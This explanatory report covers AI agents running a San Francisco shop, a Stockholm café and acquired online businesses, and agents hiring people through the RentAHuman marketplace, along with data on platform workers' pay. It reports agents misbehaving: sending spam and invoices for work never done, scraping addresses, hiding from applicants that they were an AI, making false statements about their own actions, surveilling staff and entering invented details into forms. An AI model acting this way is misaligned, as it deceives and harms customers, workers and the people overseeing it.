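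The seven agents also behaved much worse than those in MMM-Bench, which had stricter rules. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

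### Andon Market

An agent running a physical shop has more time and money to work with, but it also has to deal with rent, shelves and staff. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a store in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighbourhood, and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Luna got a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and access to the security cameras. According to SFist (2026), it had to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, didn't expect the shop to make much money.

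Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, and commissioned a mural. *Andon Market*, published by blooloop, recounts that it also recognised that it needed people, so it posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna decided whom to hire, though Andon Labs is formally their employer. In some cases it chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would make hiring harder, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An applicant would reasonably want to know who or what would be setting their shifts.

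The shop opened in April 2026, but Luna had failed to schedule any staff for opening day. It also placed large orders for things the shop didn't need. Luna told KTVU that it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists Luna's false statements about its own actions, its surveillance of the staff, and its attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

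Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna ran. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and schedules, most without human input. When a tool broke or the strategy was unclear, Luna asked "the Board". In Fortune (2026), Petersson says Andon Labs' businesses have no human "decision-makers", although people do the physical work. But an SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

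Slashdot reports that Luna kept track of deliveries and wrote to suppliers, while the staff did the physical work. When Luna asked the clerk to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignored the request to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called it a "decent manager" because it was flexible when employees needed time off.

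That flexibility became a problem when one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. In August, Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. SFGate adds that the employee had also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's credit card.

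Luna acted only when prompted, and people made the final decision to fire the worker. Andon Labs therefore overstated Luna's part when it said that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Petersson more modestly concluded that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he'd ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money.

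By September the shop's funds had dropped from $100,000 to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to SFGate. Its reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The shelves held board games, candles, soap dispensers, paperbacks and a few snacks. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell the reporter a soda, so the reporter had to order it by phone from Luna, the AI agent running the shop, which misheard the brand, Olipop, as "lollipop".

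The shop spent $40,000 more than it earned in about five months, or $8,000 a month. Part of that presumably went to fitting out and stocking the shop, and a person with the same lease might have lost money too. But rent and a slow start can't explain the choice of goods, or why buying a soda required a phone call.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the shop and put an agent called Mona in charge, this time running on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. The baristas made the coffee and took instructions through Slack.

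Mona was much worse at the daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread. On others it ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

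By mid-May 2026, the café that Andon Labs had handed to an AI had taken in $5,700 in about four weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Those sales may be a good start for a new café, but the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) made the whole venture sound like a success. Andon Labs hoped that the spending was mostly the one-time cost of opening.

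The AI-run café in Stockholm still made no profit in November and recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, model fees alone equalled or exceeded revenue. If a purchase averages $6, ten bring in $60, which has to cover ingredients, wages and rent before anything is left for the agent. The same fees would hardly matter to a café with 300 customers a day. Small businesses are cheap to test but hard for an agent to run profitably, because the agent uses much of the same computing to order bread for ten customers as for 300.

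In September Andon Labs released Pion, the software behind these businesses, to other people as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, banking, a browser and computers, so that an owner can hand over a whole company to them. MMM-Bench ran on it two months later. Because Andon Labs offers Pion to others, it has an interest in showing that agents can run companies, which makes its reports of losses more believable.

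### Businesses with existing customers

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, buys businesses that already have customers, which avoids the problem of finding the first ones. Its founders include Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, who sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft in 2017. In July 2026 Skyfall announced plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double its revenue within six months. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the resulting system, Steve-001, as a network of agents with different jobs, such as growth and engineering, that now runs three small digital businesses. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

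The growth agent gave a routine website update to the engineering agent, which sent it back, and the two kept passing it between them. One of them lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree. That is a more useful response than anything Seymour Cash managed. However, it is a single example, and it comes from the company that built the system.

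According to Skyfall's figures, monthly revenue rose 127.7 percent at one business. At the second, it was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. The third was too new to assess. These are the best results so far from real businesses managed by an agent, and they at least suggest that Steve can take over an existing business without quickly ruining it.

The revenue figures don't show that Steve makes money. Suppose the first business's monthly revenue rose from $10,000 to $22,770 because Steve spent an extra $14,000 a month on advertising. Revenue would have grown by 127.7 percent, but monthly profit would have fallen by $1,230, before any model fees. It is also unclear how much of the growth came from Steve. Skyfall was looking for companies run by their owners or by a few staff and contractors, and such a business might grow under any new owner with time and money to spend on it. The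 human who approves the main decisions may have contributed too. A fair test would take a dozen similar businesses, assign half of them at random to Steve and half to human managers with the same budget, and compare profits after a year.

The boldest claim of profit is even harder to judge. eBiz Facts' *New business ideas*, a newsletter, reports that an agent called Felix made $177,000 after its owner, Nat Eliason, told it to invent a product it could create by itself and put up for sale. The figure could be sales or profit, and Eliason may have helped, for example by telling people about the product. If the figure is accurate, an agent's product can sell well. But one success is weak evidence of the usual result, because newsletters rarely cover people whose agents earned nothing.

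### Which failures have shrunk

Poor memory explains many of the mistakes in both the shop and the café. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the orders of gloves and napkins to this limit. Once Mona's earlier orders dropped out of the window, it lost track of them. Luna's forgotten attendance policy is a similar case. Newer models seem to handle long jobs better, at least in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its simulated test as a measure of reliability over many millions of tokens, and the best scores have climbed steadily. But Luna still ran on Sonnet 4.6 in August, and the newest models in MMM-Bench worked for only 77 hours, which is too short for forgetting to do much damage. So the improvement has yet to be confirmed in a real business that runs for months.

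It is less clear that agents have become harder to manipulate. Claudius gave fewer discounts in its second phase, and better instructions helped, but Anthropic admits that its employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. The Wall Street Journal's reporters, who were fresh and determined, emptied the machine. Nothing similar has happened to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra in public, and MMM-Bench's few customers had little reason to try to manipulate the agents. Owners also have to worry about agents deceiving other people. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have yet. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date, so models of the same generation can differ a lot in this respect.

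Agents that Andon Labs deployed in the spring of 2026 made all the mistakes about physical surroundings, such as the eggs and the electrical cover. No newer model has had a comparable trial in a shop or café. Staff catch many of these errors, because a barista knows that there's no stove and a clerk can ignore a pointless request. But the business has to pay those staff, and this protection works only if they feel free to disobey.

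Agents have improved least at judging what people want to buy. Luna filled a shop with candles that few people wanted, and Mona's café never had enough customers. Even the newest models made only 12 sales across 15 businesses. Seven models sold nothing in Bottleneck Labs' test in September, and Claude alone made 11 sales in a similar length of time in December. That may be progress, but the two tests had different budgets and rules. Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Rescheck Desk's results support that view, because it would have covered its costs by selling two more reports from the same advertising.

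An owner deciding today would be safer putting an agent in charge of orders, prices and correspondence at a business that already has customers, with a person approving the large decisions. Steve-001 works roughly this way. This arrangement would give agents control over a good deal of spending without requiring them to build a company from nothing, but it depends on people to choose the business, put up the money and step in when the agent gets stuck.

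## How an agent hires a person through a task marketplace

Agents that run businesses still need people for physical work. Luna hired regular staff, but an agent with an online shop may need someone for only an hour. Suppose a forklift at a Sacramento warehouse crushes part of a delivery of 200 cases for the phone-case shop. The agent can't tell from the warehouse's email how many it can still sell, so it needs someone to go there, open the boxes and photograph the contents.

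The best-known place for an agent to hire a person is RentAHuman, a task marketplace, where requesters post short paid tasks and workers apply for them. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built the site in a day and a half with AI writing the code, and launched it with his co-founder Patricia Tani on February 1, 2026. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that 130 people had offered their services by the next morning and more than 100,000 within days.

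Most of what outsiders know about the site comes from two studies of its public listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, uses 303 listings collected on February 20, less than three weeks after the launch. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) uses 981 collected on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Both samples are incomplete, and they show what requesters asked for but not private messages or payments.

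### Describing and posting the task

The agent starts by writing down what it needs, where, and what proof it will accept. It might offer $25 for someone to go to the warehouse by 5 p.m. on Thursday, open the four boxes with the shop's order number, and photograph every damaged case. The agent may not foresee problems that someone who had been to the warehouse would expect. The guard at the gate may ask for written permission from the shop's owner, or the boxes may be on a shelf that only a forklift can reach. The agent has to plan for these problems in advance or answer questions while the worker waits.

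It also helps to explain what the task is for. A worker who knows that the photos will support an insurance claim will probably photograph the crushed pallet too. Requesters don't always explain. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did the task.

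To post the task, the agent needs a connection to RentAHuman, which its developer can set up through an API (a set of commands that one program sends to another) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside software. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an agent can then search profiles, post tasks, message applicants, book workers and pay into escrow without opening the website.

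The advertised price is for each worker, so an agent that mistakenly asks for four workers because there are four boxes offers $100 for a $25 job. A Russian rival listed on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, adds a 20 percent fee, so the same mistake there would tie up $120.

A typical offer for the warehouse job would be $25, the median price per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar found after excluding two joke listings at around $1 million. They also found that 37.5 percent of listings offered less than $10. About one listing in seven quoted an hourly rate, so the median mixes prices for whole tasks with prices for an hour's work. It is also a median of offers, most of which never led to a payment.

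The marketplace also has to check listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found some listings for help with fraud, impersonation and other abuse, and simple screening rules would have caught most of them.

### Choosing a worker

The agent can book someone directly from the profiles, which list skills, location and hourly rate, or post a listing and wait for applications. In February the median listing had 29 applications and the most popular had 7,815. An agent can read 29 applications in seconds, but workers write their own profiles, so it has little reliable information for choosing among them. Becher reports that RentAHuman sells verified accounts for $9.99 a month, so a worker may be unverified only because they don't want to pay before earning anything.

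*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruiting, explains why errors in an early search are hard to repair. If the agent searches only for profiles that mention "inspection", it will miss the retired warehouse worker who wrote "forklift driver", and ranking the results well won't add that worker to them. The review's framework also treats missing information as unknown. If a profile doesn't mention a car, the agent shouldn't treat this as evidence that the worker has none, since it can message the worker to ask. The worker also has to want the job, which a search by skill and price doesn't show.

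Agents may also form unfounded biases from the results of their own hiring. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Language models assigned imaginary candidates to jobs and were told after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups, and all were equally likely to succeed at any job. People who had played the same game formed prejudices from a few bad results. For example, after one member of the Tufa group failed as a doctor, they were unlikely to hire another Tufa for that job. The models were even more likely than people to develop such biases.

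The shop's agent could make the same mistake. If its first worker from one part of Sacramento sent blurred photos, it could stop hiring from that area and never find out that it was wrong. A human manager can do this too, but thousands of shops might use the same model and repeat the mistake.

### Interviews conducted by AI

The best evidence that AI can help choose workers comes from ordinary jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Human recruiters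 then reviewed every interview and the standardised test results, and decided whom to hire.

In the AI interview group, 9.73 percent of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent in the human interview group, an increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay in one for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results.

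These last two figures cover all applicants, so they partly reflect the larger number of offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, those with an AI interview were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to still be there after a month. These smaller differences are better evidence about the quality of the match. If the recruiters had lowered their standards for the AI group, its hires would probably have left sooner. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the AI group's hires were also no less productive.

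The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and its transcripts contained more of the kinds of answers that predict an offer. Letting applicants take the interview whenever they liked may also have helped. When given a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. These applicants had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person, so companies that offer the choice shouldn't infer much from it.

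The AI interviews also had drawbacks. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 percent. Applicants got their interviews sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 without the AI. For people who ended up in a job, the whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. The study also reported results favourable to the AI interviews, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company after it ended.

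How much of this applies to a warehouse errand depends partly on cost. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that each AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, excluding a one-time set-up cost. Interviewing all 29 applicants for a typical RentAHuman task would cost $38 to $88, more than the $25 the task pays. The shop's agent could interview a shortlist of three for less than $10, or just exchange a few messages.

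The experiment also leaves out the final decision, which an agent on RentAHuman can make alone. None of the research covered in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* shows that software can safely make final hiring decisions. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* that companies can't yet leave the more nuanced evaluation of candidates entirely to AI. But a bad choice matters much less for a single errand than for a job, and the shop can limit its loss by paying only for photos it can use.

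### Holding the money and checking the work

RentAHuman holds the worker's pay in escrow until the requester or its agent approves the proof the worker uploads. In principle, this means the shop doesn't pay for photos it never gets, and the worker knows the $25 exists.

The protection doesn't help someone who does the work before the requester accepts their application. Mehta and Deshkumar tested this with one small task. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid.

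Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a requester may have found nobody suitable or hired someone outside the site, or the counter of filled places may not have worked. They propose requiring requesters to pay or formally reject all applicants before closing a listing. This would at least leave a record, though a dishonest requester could still reject everyone.

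A photo of damaged phone cases doesn't prove that the worker did the task, because it could be old or made by an AI. The shop's agent could also ask for GPS coordinates, a time stamp, and a picture of the worker holding the order number. Each addition makes cheating harder but also requires the worker to reveal more.

YeckehZaare calls this the proof burden and measured it in marketplace listings. Of the 981 listings collected in May, 779 described a task for a worker, while the rest were promotions, offers of services and the like. Two people read each listing independently and recorded 13 features, such as photo proof, identity proof and repeated checks. A third person settled disagreements. Each listing also got a score from 0 to 5.

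The warehouse task scores 3, with 2 points for requesting photos and 1 for requiring the worker to go somewhere in person. If the agent also asks for the worker's location, the starting value rises to 4, because location proof combined with photos and physical work counts as much more exposing. The physical work and the second type of proof then add a point each, which would make 6, so the task gets the maximum score of 5.

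Of the 779 listings, 438 (56.2 percent) scored 4 or 5. About 31 percent of listings required something that identified the worker, 27 percent required video and 24 percent required the use of an online account. Nearly one in five required work, evidence or availability on several occasions. The high-scoring listings contained 154 different combinations of requirements, so a worker learns more from the list of requirements than from the score.

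The 56.2 percent figure shows that the advertised price leaves out much of what the worker must provide. Two listings might both offer $25, one for a photo of a shop window and the other for a photo with the worker's face and location in it. But the figure doesn't show that proof was excessive in most tasks. YeckehZaare chose the scale without asking workers what bothered them, and the coding doesn't separate proof from the task itself. For example, a job that pays for a social media post requires using an account.

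*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that marketplaces must find ways to authenticate such evidence without invasive surveillance, but it leaves open how. For the warehouse, the simplest solution may be to ask the staff there to confirm the visit, which reveals only that someone came.

Genuine proof can also fail if the agent misreads it, as Luna did with photos of the electrical cover on its shop floor. An agent that mistakes a reflection for a crack would count undamaged cases as broken, and one that can't find the order number might reject good work. KlawWorker, a small rival of RentAHuman, lets workers ask for a human review when an agent rejects what they submitted. Under its terms, staff can release, return or split the money. The safeguard is sensible, but a dispute over $25 can easily cost the marketplace more in staff time than it earns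 from the task.

Some workers can't get paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer in Iran, describes learning during registration that paid tasks were not available there. The site cited no law. RentAHuman offers payment through Stripe or in cryptocurrency. In principle, a stablecoin can reach someone whose bank can't receive foreign transfers, but that doesn't help if the marketplace excludes their country. According to Becher, the founders were still fixing payment errors by hand in March 2026.

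### Far more workers than work

In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles. JURIST had reported over 776,000 in July, so sign-ups have slowed sharply since the rush in February.

There is far less work than one would expect from these numbers. Of the 779 tasks in the May sample, requesters had already cancelled 404. That leaves more than 2,000 profiles for each of the other 375 tasks, some of which workers had already started or finished. This ratio exaggerates the competition an active worker faces, because YeckehZaare's searches may have missed some tasks and many people presumably signed up out of curiosity and never came back.

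In February, RentAHuman's homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", its word for tasks, but Mehta and Deshkumar could find only 303 listings. The homepage total counts places, since one listing can hire many people, and the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places between them. A single listing for social media followers might account for 500 places. Becher's March figure of 11,300 "active bounties", compared with 590,000 workers, is probably also a count of places.

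The paper itself causes the second confusion by reporting 295 of 303 listings, or 97.4 percent, as filled or partly filled. That can't be right, because 168 listings were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50. The 295 must be places rather than listings, since the paper attributes 194 of them to nine listings. On that reading, workers had filled 295 of 12,049 places, or about 2.4 percent. A table in the paper gives a lower rate of 0.8 percent.

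The text also reports 50,953 applications, but the table gives 29,953, which matches the sum of its rows. With 295 filled places, that is roughly 100 to 170 applications per place. Unlike the ratio of profiles to tasks, this ratio counts only people who tried to get work.

According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for $5 an hour and heard from no one, so he started applying for jobs. He got no answer about a $10 job that involved listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

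Rogers then accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, but his contact changed the meeting place during the ride, and when Rogers arrived, the flyers weren't ready. A $15 fare would have cancelled out the pay for 30 flyers. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task he had tried for advertised an AI startup. This is one person's experience from the site's first weeks, but it fits the low share of filled places.

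Some people do get paid. Becher reports that Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been finished by March. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 295 filled places on February 20, though it could include direct bookings, deleted listings and three more weeks of work. In October someone earned $70 for holding a sign in a Budapest square for two hours.

Whether a marketplace like this can survive depends on where its income comes from. According to Liteplo's profile on *RentAHuman*, a page published by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs the company, the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of its launch. If all of that came from $9.99 subscriptions, about 2,000 workers were paying to look verified, and the site was earning more reliably from people looking for work than from the work itself. RentAHuman also takes a cut of each payment, which would bring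 in more if more tasks led to payment.

The company now has three employees and has moved towards larger customers. It collects data for AI and robotics companies, including recordings of household chores for training robots, and has tested an AI-managed laundromat. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. Requesters also have the least reason to prefer one applicant over another for these tasks.

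RentAHuman's rivals have even fewer listings. When YeckehZaare searched in May, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. A worker who gives up on RentAHuman therefore has little choice but to use older gig platforms, where the clients are people and companies.

### Who posts the tasks

RentAHuman presents itself as a place where agents hire people, but it is hard to find out how often they do. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at how each task reached the site. Requesters can't choose their identifiers, which begin differently depending on whether they connected through the website, the API or MCP. By this measure, 99 of the 303 listings in February (32.7 percent) were programmatic posts, meaning they came through the API or MCP. The share was highest in the first days, and from February 10 onwards it was 24.3 percent.

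YeckehZaare used the label that describes what kind of requester posted each task. Of the 779 tasks in May, 676 (87 percent) were labeled "human", 72 had a label that named an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". This seems to contradict the finding that software posted a third of the tasks.

The two results don't conflict, because a listing's label is separate from the route used to post it. In February, 300 of the 303 listings had the "human" label, including all 99 programmatic posts. Anyone relying on the labels would have concluded that people posted 99 percent of the tasks. By May, agents at least sometimes had their own label, but the user or the platform still supplies it, and outsiders can't verify it.

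How a task is posted also doesn't reliably show whether an AI decided to post it. A person can write a short script that posts twenty tasks through the API, much as Amazon's customers did on Mechanical Turk in 2006, and an agent that uses a web browser looks like a person. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 32.7 percent as the minimum share of tasks posted automatically, though it could be well above the share that an AI decided to post.

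Some listings look like the work of unsupervised software. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Another account, apparently a coding assistant in a programmer's editor, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer noticing. A third, which gave its reason as "I need a body", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

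One system asked workers to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer at a web address. In at least one case that address was 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer that opens it, so a worker would have had no way to submit the answer. A person would probably have noticed the mistake before posting the task, but a program could repeat it in every listing.

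Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents, rather than the agents themselves, post most of the listings. The sign in the $70 Budapest job, for example, read "An AI hired me for this job", but the idea came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site for a project. Becher's account of Rogers's experience similarly mentions startup founders closely managing supposedly autonomous bots.

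The work might change if agents posted more of the tasks. YeckehZaare compared the 72 agent-labelled tasks with the 676 human-labelled ones. Physical work, proof of location or repeated checks were involved in 75.0 percent of the agent-labelled tasks and 55.3 percent of the human-labelled ones. Overall proof scores were about the same, with 58.3 percent of agent-labelled tasks and 55.9 percent of human-labelled tasks scoring 4 or 5.

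The data can't confirm that agents ask for more physical work, though it would make sense, since they can do most of the rest themselves. YeckehZaare picked this combination of features after seeing the results, and the 72 agent-labelled tasks came from only 20 requester names, so a few busy accounts could have produced the difference. Thirty of the 72 were research fieldwork, and all of those had at least one of the three features. Of the other 42, 57 percent did, and when fieldwork is excluded from both groups, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

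## Online platform work: its size, its pay and what AI has changed

RentAHuman's 787,000 profiles are a small part of the workforce that agents could hire from. Online platform work is work that people find and get paid for through a website or app. It can be remote, such as designing a logo, or in person, such as delivering a parcel. The phone-case shop's agent could hire a designer in Dhaka as easily as one in San Francisco, but it may soon be able to design the logo itself.

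### How many people do it

The most quoted estimate of the remote workforce is 154 million to 435 million people, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the world's labour force. Datta and Chen (2023) used different methods for the low and high figures in *Working without Borders*, which they wrote for the World Bank.

The lower figure counts people who have registered on a platform. The World Bank team found 545 platforms, looked up the number of registered workers for about 60 percent of them, and estimated the rest with a model based partly on web traffic. The team then corrected for people who register on several platforms and for accounts that several people share. The slides for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* put the number of active workers at only 52 million, based on time spent on the sites. These figures leave out China.

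The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries, including China. Researchers asked people whether they had done any short online task for pay in the past 12 months. Of the 7,015 people who completed the survey, 956 were online gig workers. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and extrapolated to the rest of the world.

The 154 million figure counts people who registered on the platforms in the database, including those who never found work. The 435 million figure comes from an online survey and counts people who did platform work, even for an hour, whether or not their platform was in the database. One would expect more people to register than to find work, but these estimates suggest the opposite. Either the database missed most of the market or the survey counted too many workers. An online survey can easily overcount them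 because it reaches only people who are already online.

*How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimates that platforms had 163 million registered profiles, of which 19 million had ever obtained work and only 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. The World Bank's survey implies that online gig work is a main activity for 132.5 million people, which is hard to reconcile with those 5 million even after allowing for growth.

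The 19 million figure counts profiles. Active freelancers use 1.83 platforms on average, so Kässi and colleagues reduce the total to about 10 million people. Adjusting for shared accounts should then raise it by 21 percent, to about 12.6 million, but their paper gives 8.5 million, apparently because they divided by 1.21 instead of multiplying. All these numbers are rough, because only seven platforms revealed how many of their members had ever worked.

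The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has no reliable global count of its own. The ILO's *Realizing decent work in the platform economy* (2024) presents the World Bank's range as a count of "active" workers, which is wrong for the 154 million. INSPIR attributes to the ILO an estimate of around 150 million workers across all types of platform. But WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Gig Economy and Platform Workers*, citing the ILO in 2026, states that no accurate global estimate exists. Labour force surveys don't adequately capture these workers, and most platforms don't publish how many are active.

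Official national surveys find far fewer people than the World Bank did, even though most also count drivers and couriers. Platform workers make up 0.5 percent of employment in Chile, 1.7 percent of private employment in Brazil and 4 percent of employment in the Philippines. The Chilean and Brazilian surveys cover only main jobs in a single week, so they miss a teacher who translates at weekends. But a survey of 16 EU countries and Norway, which covered a whole year and included side jobs, still found that only 3 percent of adults did platform work.

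An agent could therefore reach tens of millions of people who would consider remote work, but probably only a few million of them have a work record it could check. RentAHuman also has many profiles and little completed work, a pattern that isn't limited to new sites with an unusual premise.

### Where they live

*Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi and colleagues, 2021) tracks workers on large online platforms, more than half of whom live in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. India's share rose from 25 percent in 2017 to 33 percent in 2021. The index covers platforms in English, Spanish and Russian, so it leaves out China, where two platforms, zbj.com and epwk.com, each had 23 million registered workers.

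Most clients are in rich countries, but demand has grown faster elsewhere. Between 2016 and 2020, job postings on one of the largest platforms rose 14 percent in North America and 130 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's survey found that about six in ten online gig workers live outside their country's capital and its ten next-largest cities. Most are under 30, and 42 percent are women. In the survey, 57 percent of responses were in languages other than English, which would be a barrier for human clients but would hardly hinder an AI agent.

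This geography helps only with remote tasks. An agent can hire a designer in Dhaka, but for physical tasks, such as opening boxes in Sacramento, it has to hire locally, at local wages, from a much smaller group of people.

### What the work pays

Posted prices make hourly pay look higher than it is, because workers also spend time finding tasks and doing unpaid work. A worker who completes a $1 task in ten minutes appears to earn $6 an hour. If she also spent five minutes searching and ten minutes on another task that she had to abandon, she earned $1 in 25 minutes, or $2.40 an hour.

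*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser extension to record when workers accepted and submitted tasks. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the extension logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

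The exact median hourly pay depends on how one counts working time. Workers often accept several tasks at once so nobody else takes them, then do them one by one. Adding up the time from acceptance to submission for each task counts some minutes twice and gives $1.77. Merging overlapping tasks gives $2.11, and treating gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work gives $1.99. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more tasks.

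These figures are now historical because Mechanical Turk has closed, but people kept using them for years. A letter from US legislators about the treatment of data workers cites the $1.77 median, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

Newer studies still find a lot of unpaid time. In ILO surveys, people on microtask platforms do about 20 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, and freelancers do about 23 minutes. In 2024, Latif surveyed 52 experienced freelancers in Kenya, who reported 38.8 paid and 19.7 unpaid hours a week (*Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, 2026). At that ratio, a freelancer who charges $10 an hour earns $6.63 per hour worked. Most of those surveyed were graduates with at least a year on the platforms, so beginners may well spend more time looking for work.

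Pay varies by country and kind of work. The ILO surveyed more than a thousand remote platform workers in 21 Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025). eTrade for all reports that their median income was $2.57 an hour and their average was $5.48. The gap suggests that a minority earn much more than the rest. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that three-quarters of Egyptian data workers rely on income from data work to pay their bills, although they earn less than half the minimum wage.

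*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, gives median pay of $15 an hour among surveyed US workers who train and test AI systems. Two-thirds of them spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spend more than eight. Only 30 percent are paid for that time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 30 hours who spends another eight waiting unpaid would average $11.84 an hour. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer a union's survey.

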